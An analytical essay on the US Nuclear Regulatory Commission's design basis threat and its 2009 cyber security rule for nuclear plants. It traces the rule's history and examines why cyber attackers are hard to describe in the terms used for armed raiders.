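# Specifying cyber adversaries: the nuclear design basis threat, the NRC cyber security rule and AI labs

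## Design basis threats, the NRC and the computers in a nuclear plant

A design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the adversary that a facility's protection must be able to defeat. Governments use DBTs chiefly for nuclear plants and stores of nuclear material, where a successful attack could spread radioactivity or give attackers material for nuclear weapons. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, writes the DBTs. Its regulations have contained them since 1979, according to an NRC FAQ. The company that holds a plant's licence, the licensee, must build a defence that can defeat the adversary the DBT describes.

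Between 2002 and 2009 the NRC extended this approach from gunmen and truck bombs to cyber attack. The result was a regulation on plant computers, section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), usually called the cyber security rule. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, must also decide how strong an attacker to prepare for, and most of their adversaries would attack through computers.

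### From threat assessment to design basis threat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes guidance on how a country should write a DBT. The process starts with a threat assessment, in which intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces, computer security centres and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about existing adversaries. The assessment covers those adversaries' motives, intentions and capabilities. In the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a guide from 2021, five tasks turn that assessment into a DBT:

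1. Officials screen out adversaries who could not cause unacceptable radiological consequences, or who have neither the motive nor the intention to do so. They may not drop an adversary on the ground that a plant's existing defences would stop it.
2. They sort the remaining adversaries into types and collect each type's attributes. The result has to be a combination that could realistically occur in one adversary, so they cannot simply add up the worst feature of every group.
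3. They adjust the attributes for policy reasons. Doubt about the intelligence usually pushes the assumed capability up, and cost can push it down.
4. They tailor the description to particular facilities.
5. They take comments from other agencies and affected parties, then settle the text.

An invented example shows how a threat assessment differs from a design basis threat (DBT). Suppose a country's threat assessment lists a gang that steals copper cable, an extremist group with a dozen rifles, and a hostile foreign army. The DBT excludes the gang because it could not damage a reactor, and the army because no plant operator could fight it and defending against it is the state's responsibility. The DBT attacker is modelled on the extremists, perhaps with a few more people and better explosives than they have been seen to use, because intelligence is limited and the plant will stand for decades.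 This attacker may match no real group. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), an earlier edition of the guidance, describes a DBT as "not intended to be a statement about actual, prevailing threats".

A risk estimate, unlike a DBT, combines the likelihood of an attack with the vulnerability of the target and the harm that would follow. Officials do consider likelihood in the threat assessment, when they examine which actions an adversary might take, but once the DBT exists, the licensee's duty no longer depends on it. If analysts halved their estimate of the chance of an armed raid next year, the plant would still have to be able to defeat the same raiders until the government changed the DBT.

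The fixed description gives a plant's engineers something to design against and inspectors something to test against. The IAEA factsheet *Design Basis Threat* adds that a DBT helps a country avoid overdesigned protection and keeps requirements consistent between facilities.

### How strong an attacker the NRC assumes

NRC staff have reviewed threats with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979. The staff examine tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, and other federal agencies comment on the results. The Commission, which governs the agency, then decides what belongs in the DBT. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule that revised the DBT regulation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, also describes how the agency chose the size of the attacking force. Analysts examined hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years,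 including the few very large ones, and compared the results with known attacks on protected facilities and with terrorist training manuals.

The NRC limits the DBT to the largest adversary against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend. It did not use the worst imaginable attack because there is no limit to what people can imagine. The Commission left air attack out of the DBT because actively stopping an aircraft would take military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, which a licensee's guards cannot have. It assigned active defence to the military and other federal agencies and required plants to prepare measures to limit the damage from a crash. About 820 public comments had asked for steel-beam shields or similar barriers around reactors.

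A 1967 regulation also exempts licensees from defending against "enemies of the state". The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote it amid concern that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. The NRC treats this exemption as separate from the DBT, which describes what attackers can do without considering who sponsors them.

Critics of the 2007 rule argued that it used cost to limit the threat a plant must defend against, and that it left a gap between what the licensee must stop and what the government would stop. Some wanted plants to be ready for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in the 2001 attacks. The NRC replied that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, and that it had not done so. It said it may consider cost when choosing among ways to carry out the rule. It declined to draw a precise line between the duties of the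 plant and the government. It expected that guards facing a stronger force than the rule requires them to stop would still fight, with gradually declining effectiveness.

That reply addresses the criticism about cost better than the criticism about the gap. The DBT's upper limit is what private guards can handle, so it depends partly on the defender. An attacker whom only the military could stop falls outside the DBT, however plausible the attack, and the public then relies on help arriving in time.

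### The two threats in 10 CFR 73.1

Section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*, contains two DBTs. One covers radiological sabotage, an attack that could release radiation. The other covers theft or diversion of strategic special nuclear material, such as plutonium, above a set quantity. Their public wording is almost identical.

| Attribute | What the public text specifies |
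|---|---|
| Tactics | Violent assault from outside, stealth, or deception, including diversions |
| Numbers and grouping | One group at one entry point; several groups at several entry points; groups and individuals together; individuals at separate entry points. No head count |
| Training and commitment | Well-trained people, including some with military skills, who are willing to kill or be killed |
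| Knowledge | Enough to pick out the equipment or locations that a successful attack requires |
| Inside help | Active, such as disabling alarms or joining the fight; passive, such as passing on information; or both |
| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and effective long-range accuracy |
| Hand-carried equipment | Incapacitating agents, and explosives for forcing entry or destroying equipment |
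| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles to carry people and equipment |
| Vehicle bombs | A bomb on land or on water, possibly timed to coincide with an assault |

Each DBT also includes an internal threat, listed separately from the insider who helps an outside force. Since 2007, each has also included a cyber attack, but without specifying any attributes for it.

The plant must be ready for every grouping in the table. A defence that could stop one large group but not several small ones at different gates, or the reverse, would fail the rule. The NRC removed the older phrases "several persons" and "small group" because people read them in different ways. In the NRC's armed exercises, the mock attackers can therefore concentrate or split up depending on where the plant looks weak.

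Power reactors have to defend only against the sabotage threat. Used reactor fuel is a poor target for thieves because it is large, hot and intensely radioactive. The theft threat applies to a small class of fuel facilities that handle weapons-usable material, which must also defend against sabotage.

In 2005 the NRC allowed one power plant, Duke Energy's Catawba, to test four fuel assemblies that contained enough plutonium for the design basis threat for theft to formally apply. Each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and less than six per cent of its material was plutonium. The NRC exempted the plant from several of the theft protections because a thief would have needed a large amount of the material and an elaborate process to extract the plutonium.

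### Safeguards Information

The table omits the number of attackers, their exact weapons and ammunition, and the size of the vehicle bomb, all of which are secret. The NRC keeps these details in adversary characteristics documents, which contain classified material or Safeguards Information, a separate legal category for sensitive details of nuclear security. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who produces, receives or acquires Safeguards Information must protect it, whether or not they work for a licensee. Reading the documents requires clearance and a specific need to know. During the 2007 rulemaking, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which is the industry's trade group, and the states of New Jersey and Illinois met both conditions, but members of the public did not.

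Secrecy is meant to keep attackers from learning how large a force a plant must be able to defend against. It also lets the NRC change the specifics without a new public rule, provided they stay within the scope of the published text. Several commenters called this secret rulemaking. Industry commenters also objected and wanted the documents made part of the rule, so that licensees would have a say in changes.

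The NRC answered that the documents are guidance, which nobody can enforce as law, and that all the binding requirements are public. It agreed to document its reasons for future changes. Its answer may be legally correct, but a licensee cannot work out how many guards to hire from a rule that doesn't give the number of attackers. In practice the unpublished documents determine how large an attack a plant prepares for, and an outsider cannot check whether that size is sensible.

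### The computers in a plant

The cyber security rule applies to computers and networks according to the work they support. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* names safety-related and important-to-safety functions, security functions, and emergency preparedness functions, including communications with the outside. People in the field shorten this list to SSEP functions. Support systems count too if their compromise would harm one of those functions. In plain terms, a plant has five kinds of computer system:

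- **Reactor protection.** These systems watch measurements such as temperature and pressure and shut the reactor down when a reading passes a set limit. Related equipment starts emergency cooling.
- **Plant control.** Operators use these systems to run pumps, valves and the turbine from hour to hour. A fault here may force an unplanned shutdown even when the protection systems work perfectly.
- **Security systems.** Badge readers, cameras, intrusion alarms and the consoles at which guards watch them all belong here.
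- **Emergency communications.** Staff use these to raise the alarm, share information during an accident and reach outside authorities.
- **The business network.** It carries email, payroll, purchasing and office documents, and it usually connects to the internet. The rule does not name it.

The connections between these systems can be pictured as three rings around the reactor. The inner ring holds the protection, control and physical security systems, on networks kept apart from one another where necessary. The middle ring holds computers that collect plant readings for engineers and emergency staff. The outer ring is the business network, with the internet beyond it. Emergency communications cross the rings because they must reach people outside.

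Real plants differ in how many levels they have and where they place each system. The principle, from the NRC's inspection procedure *Cybersecurity* (2026), is that the systems that need the most security sit behind the most and the strongest boundaries.

Three kinds of boundary separate the rings. A firewall lets through only the traffic its settings allow. An air gap is the absence of any network connection. A one-way device passes data in a single direction, so an engineer at an office desk can read the turbine's temperature but cannot send a command back to the turbine.

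These boundaries control network traffic but not what people carry across them. A technician may take a laptop or memory stick to a controller in the inner ring to update its software, and a replacement part may arrive with malicious code already inside. The NRC procedure therefore treats portable media, physical access and the supply chain as attack pathways, meaning routes to a device, alongside wired and wireless connections. The individual devices that a licensee must protect are called its "critical digital assets".

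A computer matters to physical security even when it cannot harm the reactor. The IAEA gives the example of a blended attack, in which armed intruders enter with electronically falsified credentials. It considers a cyber attack alone very unlikely to be enough to steal nuclear material, but such an attack could disable the measures that detect or delay a thief.

### High assurance and reasonable assurance

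Under the cyber security rule, a licensee must provide "high assurance" that its systems are adequately protected against cyber attacks, up to and including the DBT. "Adequately" refers to the level of protection, and "high assurance" refers to how certain it must be that the systems have it. The rule sets no number for either, so a licensee does not have to show, for example, that an attack would fail 99 times in 100.

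The NRC procedure in force since January 1, 2026 treats "high assurance" as equivalent to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", though a newcomer would probably think the first phrase was stricter. The procedure cites a Commission policy recorded in an October 2016 memorandum about the armed exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. The NRC had already used both phrases about defence against the DBT in the 2007 rule, where it wrote that licensees must defend against the DBT with high assurance and that defences designed to it give the Commission reasonable assurance that the public is adequately protected.

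This equivalence makes the standard less demanding than its wording suggests. A licensee does not have to prove that no attacker within the DBT could ever get through, and the word "high" adds no margin above adequate protection. There is no probability to calculate, so inspectors judge whether a licensee meets the standard by checking a sample of its systems against the rule and against its cyber security plan, in which it has told the NRC how it will comply.

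## How cyber attack entered the nuclear adversary baseline, 2002 to 2009

The NRC added cyber attack to its requirements in stages. It first addressed the threat in two secret orders, in 2002 and 2003, then added it to the public DBT in 2007 and issued a separate regulation on plant computers in 2009. The agency had little earlier work to build on. Its 1996 guide to computers in reactor safety systems was three pages long and did not mention security, according to The Register's *US to tighten nuclear cyber security* (2005).

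### The orders of 2002 and 2003

An NRC order changes the licences of the companies it names and can take effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. After September 11, 2001, the agency sent its licensees a series of advisories about the threat. On February 25, 2002, it issued orders that made the resulting measures formal requirements and added new ones (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2003).

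The order to power reactors, EA-02-026, covered much more than computers. One part dealt with keeping nuclear fuel cool after a fire or explosion had destroyed large areas of a plant. The cyber provisions are secret, but in 2007 the NRC summarised them as requiring licensees to "consider and address cyber safety and security vulnerabilities".

The second order, EA-03-086 of April 29, 2003, revised the DBT. The new threat description was in an attachment, and the cover letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issuance of Order Requiring Compliance with Revised Design Basis Threat* (2003), was headed "Safeguards Information". A parallel order, EA-03-087, also contained language on cyber attack. The agency's press release that day, *NRC Approves Changes to the Design Basis Threat and Issues Orders* (2003), justified the revised DBT on the basis of what private guards could be expected to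 stop.

The two orders imposed different duties. A licensee can meet a duty to address vulnerabilities by finding and dealing with weak points. Once cyber attack is part of the DBT, the licensee must also assess whether its defences as a whole would stop the attacker the DBT describes.

The NRC's accounts differ slightly on when that change came. Its *Backgrounder on Cyber Security*, from April 2010, says that the 2003 order added cyber attack "for the first time" to the threats plants must defend against. In 2021 the NRC wrote that the same order made licensees address "additional cyber attack characteristics", which suggests that the 2002 order already contained some. Both orders remain closed to the public, so outsiders cannot determine when the change came or what the characteristics were.

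In October 2004 the NRC published a method for plants to assess their own cyber security, and in 2005 it endorsed a programme that the Nuclear Energy Institute had written for its members. It also proposed replacing the three-page 1996 guide with a 15-page version that applied security to every stage of a safety system's life, from design to retirement.

### Davis-Besse and Browns Ferry

Two incidents in these years showed that network problems could disable equipment at a nuclear plant. The NRC described them in notices to licensees in August 2003 and April 2007.

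The first happened at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, on January 25, 2003, three months before the second order. Slammer, a self-copying program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, was spreading across the internet that day. It reached the company's network through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, then crossed into the plant's network and infected a server. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but nobody had installed it on that server.

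The worm's traffic clogged the network until computers could no longer communicate. Operators lost the safety parameter display system, which shows the most important reactor readings on one screen, for almost five hours, and the plant process computer, which collects data from across the plant, for just over six. They still had conventional analog instruments, which the worm could not affect. The reactor had been shut down for repairs since February 2002. Slammer spread by picking internet addresses at random, not by targeting Davis-Besse, and it infected tens of thousands of machines around the world.

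On August 19, 2006, both recirculation pumps, which drive water through the reactor core, stopped at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. Heavy traffic on the plant's internal control network had caused the digital controllers for the pumps' motor drives to stop responding. A controller for equipment that purifies water returning from the turbine also failed.

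The licensee could not determine whether that controller had flooded the network as it failed, or whether traffic from elsewhere had overwhelmed all the controllers. It attributed the pump failure to controllers that could not handle the traffic, not to an intruder. The shutdown worked, and the licensee afterwards installed firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach the controllers.

The incidents are good evidence that a fault in one device, or a program not aimed at any plant, can disable operators' displays or force a shutdown. They are weaker evidence about sabotage, because neither came close to damaging a reactor core and nobody chose the target or the timing, as a deliberate attacker would. The NRC mentioned neither incident when it explained in 2007 why it was adding cyber attack to the public DBT.

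### Three words in section 73.1

Congress started the public process with the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, which required the NRC to revise the DBT by regulation and to consider twelve factors. The second was an assessment of "physical, cyber, biochemical, and other terrorist threats". The NRC did not have to include any of the factors in the rule, and its first draft, in November 2005, did not mention cyber attack. The agency later maintained that the draft had implicitly included it.

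The final rule made cyber attack an explicit part of the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's voting record, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), shows that four commissioners approved the whole rule and a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved part of it. Chairman Dale Klein and Commissioner Edward McGaffigan each specifically supported the addition of cyber attack.

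The entire attribute, which appears in the same form in the sabotage threat and the theft threat, reads: "A cyber attack."

By comparison, the description of the armed assault in the sabotage threat is about 190 words long and covers details from the attackers' grouping to their vehicles. The description of each vehicle bomb is only 13 words long, but it includes the detail that the bombing may coincide with an assault. The cyber attribute has no comparable details and does not specify whether the cyber attack might support an armed raid.

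The only other attribute as short as the one on cyber attack is "An internal threat", which the NRC shortened deliberately. The old text had referred to an insider, "including an employee (in any position)", and the agency wanted more freedom to define who that might be. A short attribute therefore does not prove that the NRC took the threat lightly. But other public regulations already covered how licensees should screen people given access to a plant, while no comparable public regulation on cyber attack existed in 2007.

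In the preamble, which explains the new rule, the NRC added a one-sentence definition of a cyber attack as the capability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to alter or destroy data and code, block access to systems, and stop computers and the equipment they control from working. This describes what an attack does to a plant, but not the attacker's skill, resources, time or access, which would distinguish an amateur from a trained team. The secret adversary documents may contain more detail.

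The preamble gives four reasons for the addition:

- The government's *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, from February 2003, suggested that cyber threats would probably grow in capability and frequency.
- Licensees had already started cyber security programmes.
- The NRC had proposed a regulation on plant computers in October 2006.
- The Energy Policy Act had told it to consider the subject.

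Only the first reason concerns attackers, and it rests on a general national forecast. The NRC also cited intelligence and law enforcement information as a basis for including cyber attack, but did not describe any of it. For the size of the armed force, by contrast, it could cite its study of past attacks.

Few public comments addressed the subject. One commenter wanted independent experts to assess the whole range of plant computers and the consequences of attacks on them. The commenter also wanted the DBT to incorporate the experts' findings, along with a protocol for detecting an attack quickly and recovering important functions. The NRC replied that it agreed. It added the three words and pointed to the protective measures in its other proposal, but did not commit to an independent assessment. Leaving detection and recovery out of the DBT was consistent with the agency's general approach,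 since both are part of the defence.

Another commenter argued that the NRC had underestimated the rule's effect on licensees. The agency answered that even the explicit cyber attribute would add no burden, because the 2002 order had already made plants address cyber security and they had since received the self-assessment method, the results of pilot studies and industry guidance. It also said they would not have to change their approved security plans. If the agency was right, the 2007 rule changed little inside existing plants. It mainly made the duty public and extended it to future licensees, whom the orders did not cover.

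### From section 73.55(m) to section 73.54

The NRC was referring to *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, its proposed rule on general security at power reactors, published on October 26, 2006, while the design basis threat rule was still in draft. One paragraph, 73.55(m), covered computers, in a section that was otherwise mostly about physical protection. That paragraph would have required licensees to protect any computer system whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, and to assess and manage cyber risks systematically.

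The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 48 comment letters on the whole package and held public meetings in Maryland and Las Vegas. One comment was that the draft's term "protected computer system" was unclear. The agency responded by listing the kinds of function those systems serve, which became the SSEP functions in the final text.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published that text in *Power Reactor Security Requirements* on March 27, 2009, and it took effect on May 26. It moved the computer requirements into their own section, 73.54. The NRC said it did this because running a cyber security programme takes independent technical expertise that a plant's security staff would not necessarily have, and because a separate section would be easier to extend to other types of nuclear facility later.

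In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule, arguing in part that the agency had added the language on scope after the comment period. The NRC denied the petition in 2021, replying that the 2006 draft had already named safety, security and emergency preparedness, and that the final list was a "logical outgrowth" of that draft. The reply is reasonable about the categories, because a reader of the draft could have foreseen all three. The industry's larger complaint, however, was about how many individual devices those categories cover.

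### What section 73.54 adds

Section 73.54 adds detail about the plant but almost nothing about the attacker. It refers licensees back to the three words in 73.1 for the DBT. Its phrase "up to and including" the DBT implies an upper limit, but the public text sets none for cyber attack.

The rule first identifies the functions to protect and the harms to prevent. The Code of Federal Regulations lists attacks that would damage the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, deny access to systems or data, or interfere with the operation of equipment. Confidentiality is new, since the NRC's 2007 definition of a cyber attack covered altering and destroying data but not stealing it.

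Next, the licensee must analyse its own computers and networks and decide which assets need protection. The NRC did not supply a list of devices, because it thought licensees were well placed to judge which of their systems matter to safety and security.

The licensee must then protect those assets with security controls (specific protective measures) and defence in depth. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces others. Under 73.54 these layers must let the licensee detect an attack, respond to it and recover from it. The rule is therefore written on the assumption that some attacks will get past the outer defences, and it requires the detection and recovery that the commenter had asked for in 2007. The licensee must also train staff and contractors, and evaluate any change to a protected asset before making it. The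 cyber security programme is part of the plant's physical protection programme.

Finally, each licensee had to describe its approach in a cyber security plan and send it to the NRC by November 23, 2009, with a proposed timetable. The plan must fit the conditions at the site and explain how the licensee will detect attacks in time, limit their consequences, fix the weaknesses that attackers exploited and restore the affected equipment. NRC staff review the plan and can ask for more information. Once they approve it, it becomes part of the plant's operating licence, and the NRC can enforce it. The licensee does not have to submit its detailed procedures and site analysis for approval, but inspectors can examine them.

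The plan makes a short regulation enforceable. Suppose a plant has a display like the one that failed at Davis-Besse. Its licensee learns from section 73.1 only that somebody might attack by computer. Under 73.54, the licensee must work out whether losing the display would harm a safety or emergency function. If it would, the licensee must protect the display and be able to detect an attack on it and restore it. The rule does not specify a firewall on the contractor's line or a deadline for installing software fixes, but inspectors can hold the licensee to such measures if it commits to them in its plan.

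In January 2010 the NRC published a guide to one acceptable way of meeting the rule. The guide drew on recommendations from standards bodies and the Department of Homeland Security. The plans took much longer to carry out than to write. The NRC began inspecting the programmes in 2013. In 2015, more than a decade after the first order, it still expected that some plans might not be fully effective for several years. The text of 73.54 has changed only once since 2009, and the NRC proposed a revision in 2026.

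### The 2015 notification rule

The 2009 rule did not require licensees to tell the NRC about a cyber attack, and its one amendment added that requirement. The agency had moved its new reporting provisions into a separate rulemaking, which also dealt with more powerful weapons for guards. When questions about firearms background checks delayed that rulemaking, the NRC split off the cyber provisions and issued them on November 2, 2015, as section 73.77.

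Until then, licensees had reported cyber events voluntarily, in response to NRC security advisories. The agency said in the Federal Register that these reports had been useful, for instance in revealing that suppliers' software updates contained malicious code. But a licensee could report late or not at all. The new rule required notification within time limits measured in hours. Licensees had to comply by May 2, 2016.

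The NRC argued for prompt reporting mainly because someone can launch a cyber attack remotely against several reactors at once. A prompt report from one plant lets the agency warn the others, along with the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence and law enforcement agencies. One commenter asked that the duty to report begin at each plant only when its cyber security plan took effect. The NRC refused because waiting for the unfinished plans would have delayed the warnings for years.

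## Why a cyber adversary is hard to describe in design basis terms

A description of armed attackers limits them because each attribute is harder for them to increase. Ten raiders are harder to recruit, hide and transport than five, and heavier weapons are harder to buy and carry. A licensee can work out how many guards it needs and how strong its barriers must be from the number of attackers and the type of weapon. The public text gives no comparable attributes for a cyber attack, and most of those it uses for a raid would not limit a cyber attacker or help a licensee work out what protection it needs.

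### The physical attributes, one at a time

Head count, weapons, willingness to die, time and distance mostly do not limit an attacker who works through computers, though training, knowledge and inside help still do.

Officials can count armed attackers, although they do not always agree on how. The US government's terrorism report for 2001 described the September 11 attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted one act by four coordinated teams. The 19 hijackers were therefore either one force or four forces of about five. The NRC considered both views in its statistical study of group size. The number of attackers is much less useful for describing a cyber attack, because one person can run a program that dozens of people spent a year writing, and a plant facing twice as many attackers does not need twice as many defenders.

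A rifle has a range and an explosive charge has a weight, so engineers can calculate what each will do to a door. The law also helped the NRC limit how strong an attacker plants must be able to defeat, since private guards can generally carry only weapons that civilians can obtain. But the power of a malicious program depends on its target. The Slammer worm, for instance, could not have infected the server at Davis-Besse if somebody had installed Microsoft's fix. Firearms law also doesn't help determine how far a company's computer defences should go.

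The attackers in the DBT are willing to die. Someone working from another country does not have to be, so willingness to die no longer separates a committed attacker from a casual one. Knowledge matters at least as much as in a raid, because an intruder who wants to damage a pump must find out which controller runs it and how that controller behaves. When the NRC added knowledge of the plant to the sabotage threat in 2007, it suggested that an insider could supply that knowledge, but software can supply it too. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Dangers*, a 2014 policy brief by Boulanin and Ogilvie-White, cites Duqu, a spying program discovered in 2011, as evidence that an attacker can collect sensitive nuclear information without an insider.

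Inside help is the part of the DBT that applies best to cyber adversaries. The NRC added cyber attack to the DBT for both external and internal adversaries, and an employee with a password can help a hacker just as one with a key can help a raider. But the DBT describes only insiders who help knowingly. Roger Johnston, who led a vulnerability assessment team at Argonne National Laboratory, warned that careless employees and contractors were a greater threat than malicious ones, partly because they often help outsiders by accident. The DBT's categories of active and passive accomplices don't cover a technician who unknowingly plugs in an infected memory stick.

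People who never visit the plant complicate the attribute further. In 2007 the NRC decided that a police officer or firefighter secretly working for the attackers would count as an external adversary, not an insider. By the same logic, a corrupt programmer at a software supplier would be an outsider, even though their code runs inside the plant.

The public text sets no time limit for an attack, but once guards see armed raiders, the raiders have to reach their target before the guards stop them or help arrives. An intruder on a network can take months if nobody notices.

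An armed group also has to be physically present at the site it attacks, so raiding three plants at once would take roughly three times as many people. It therefore makes sense for each licensee to plan for an attack on its own site. A hacker, by contrast, can send the same program to every plant in the country. The NRC used that possibility to argue for prompt reporting of cyber attacks when it changed its reporting rules in 2015, but it did not change the DBT.

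### Copied tools and unknown flaws

Software is easy to copy, which makes it hard to separate weak attackers from strong ones. A group that obtains a malicious program, unlike one that captures a missile, can use it repeatedly and give copies to others. If a small gang can get a well-funded team's tools this way, a description of the gang has to include those tools, and the DBT no longer has an upper limit.

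The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in 2012, in a passage that Boulanin and Ogilvie-White quote, that attackers have to find a weakness before they can exploit it and understand a complex industrial system before they can control it. He added that a sophisticated program may be so closely fitted to one target that it is useless against another. For similar reasons, Boulanin and Ogilvie-White doubt that a terrorist group could use a government's money to acquire the skill that a complex attack needs.

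The reply holds for attacks tailored to specific equipment. Someone who wants to make a particular pump fail in a particular way has to study that pump, and copying an existing program does not replace that study. The reply is weaker for disruption, since the Slammer worm disabled two monitoring systems at Davis-Besse although it was not designed for any plant. It also depends on how much skill each new target requires. Better tools can reduce that skill, so an estimate from 2012 or 2014 is not a safe basis for a limit today.

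Software flaws cause a different problem, which remains even if officials know everything about the attacker:

1. What an attacker can do to a plant depends on the flaws in that plant's software.
2. Neither the plant nor its suppliers know about all of those flaws.
3. A description of the attacker, however accurate, therefore cannot tell a licensee what the attacker could do there.

A licensee cannot measure how long a controller will resist an attack through a flaw that nobody at the plant has found. Armed attack poses no closely equivalent problem, because a licensee can find out how long a steel door resists an explosive charge by blowing up a similar door.

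The effects are uncertain as well. Rowland, Sladek and colleagues point out in *Application of a Simplified Process to Identify and Manage Sensitive Digital Assets* (2020) that an attack can leave a control system in an indeterminate state, in which nobody can rely on it to do its job. They add that an attacker may discover that a device is more valuable than its owner thought, in which case the owner has protected it too lightly. An accident in 2008 shows how an owner could underestimate a device. Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically after an engineer updated the software on a computer that merely collected diagnostic data from the control network.

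Officials can partly avoid this problem by assuming a flaw without identifying it. The public version of the physical DBT specifies automatic weapons without naming a model. A cyber description could similarly specify an attacker who knows of one flaw that the supplier has not fixed. The licensee would then have to show that no single flaw is enough to cause serious harm.

Rowland and colleagues go further and make the description of the attacker less important. Their method first sets a level of protection for each function according to the harm that would follow if it failed or if someone altered it. Analysts then consider an adversary and a credible scenario, and adopt any stricter level that results. They use this order because they think adversary profiles and scenarios "will not have high confidence". A regulator can therefore require strong protection for a cooling system without a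 reliable picture of the attacker. But the method gives up the main benefit of a DBT, which is a stated opponent against whom the licensee can judge whether the protection is enough.

### Early access and many targets

Raiders must be at the plant when they attack, but a hacker can break in, leave a program behind and use it a year later. A hacker may also break in only to gather information. The security company Symantec thought that the designers of the Duqu malware wanted documents that would help them attack an industrial control system later. A licensee that prepares only for the day of the attack may therefore be defending a system that the attacker has already entered.

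The physical DBT already includes a similar adversary, an insider who may take a job at a plant years before helping with an attack. The licensee screens staff before giving them access, then observes their behaviour and updates their criminal records. The NRC (2026) discusses these checks in a proposal to revise its security rules. A cyber description could likewise assume that the attacker starts with control of one computer inside the plant. This would solve the problem of description, but a dormant program is harder to detect than an insider, because colleagues may notice an employee behaving strangely, whereas the program may give no sign that it is there.

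A flaw shared by several plants can make it much more likely that attacks on them all succeed, even if the risk to each plant stays the same. Suppose an attack has a one per cent chance of succeeding at any one plant. If success at one plant has no bearing on success at another, the chance that attacks on two particular plants both succeed is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But suppose both plants use a controller with the same flaw, and success depends only on whether the attacker knows about it. The attacks then either both succeed or both fail, so the chance that both succeed is one in 100, a hundred times higher than before.

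A plant that can defeat the DBT attacker will do so however many other plants are under attack, so simultaneous attacks don't change the licensee's own duty. Differences between plants also make an identical result at all of them less likely. But the NRC expects state and federal authorities to use whatever resources are necessary in response to any attack, including one beyond the DBT, and simultaneous attacks would divide those resources. A DBT that describes an attack on one plant cannot deal with this, so the regulator has to plan for it separately.

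### Changing techniques and missing exercises

Engineers need a DBT that stays the same for years, because they design barriers and guard posts to meet it. Armed attackers have changed slowly enough to allow this. Since its first DBTs, the NRC has assumed that attackers are willing to die, and its 2007 revision did not change the description of their hand-carried equipment. Techniques for breaking into computers change faster.

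Officials also have fewer cases to learn from. The NRC based the size of the armed attacking force in its design basis threat on hundreds of terrorist attacks. In December 2016 the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative listed 23 publicly disclosed cyber incidents at nuclear facilities since 1990, according to a summary in Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC reports that by 2026 no licensee had made a notification under its cyber reporting rule, because licensees used the general channels for safety and security events instead. Boulanin and Ogilvie-White note that cyber weapons are not countable and that governments have no interest in revealing them, so intelligence agencies cannot assess the threat by counting weapons, as they do with tanks and warheads.

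The NRC can update its secret adversary documents as techniques change, and the public words "A cyber attack" will not go out of date because they name no techniques. The IAEA's guide was slower to change. Its 2021 edition, written partly to deal better with cyber attacks, came 12 years after the first. A description of the attacker's resources, such as time, money and staff, should last longer than a list of techniques. But even when the description is current, a licensee still has to change its defences to match, and replacing equipment in a working reactor takes longer than revising a document.

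The lack of a convincing test for cyber defenses is a more serious problem. At least once every three years, the NRC stages an armed exercise at each power reactor site. Since October 2004, these exercises have used a mock attacking force that trains to the Commission's standards. Each exercise establishes whether the guards stopped a force with the attributes in the DBT.

Section 73.54 does not require a comparable mock attack on a plant's computers. A realistic one on a running reactor could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A licensee could let testers attack a copy of the system, or the real system while the reactor is shut down, but the result would still be hard to interpret. If the testers fail, the licensee learns that this team could not get in with the flaws it knew about. Another team with the same budget and training might know about a different flaw and succeed.

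Armed exercises are imperfect evidence too. In 2007 Wackenhut managed the mock attackers and also supplied guards to many of the plants, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. The NRC replied that it designed, ran and evaluated the exercises itself, and that no mock attacker could take part at his or her home plant. Licensees may also practise less in future, because the NRC has proposed to cut the tactical drills that reactor licensees must hold from four a year to two, and to require each guard to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year.

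These weaknesses reduce how much an exercise proves, but armed exercises still have a basic advantage, because a mock force resembles a real force of the same size with the same weapons. Two hacking teams can match in every attribute that an official might write down but differ in whether they know about the one flaw that decides the outcome.

### The argument from isolation

All of these difficulties are worst when an attacker can reach the plant's equipment over a network. The best general reply is that a plant does not have to allow network access from outside. If an air gap or a one-way device separates the control and safety systems from the outside, no command from the internet can reach them. The attacker then needs an insider, a laptop or memory stick carried in by somebody, or a supplier whose product already contains malicious code. Officials can describe these routes in terms they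 already use, since a cyber attacker with a memory stick, for example, is much like an insider with hand-carried equipment.

Isolation also limits what an attacker can do after getting in. An attacker who cannot communicate with a malicious program has to decide beforehand everything it will do. That takes much better knowledge of the plant, and knowledge is one of the attributes that is still useful for describing a cyber adversary.

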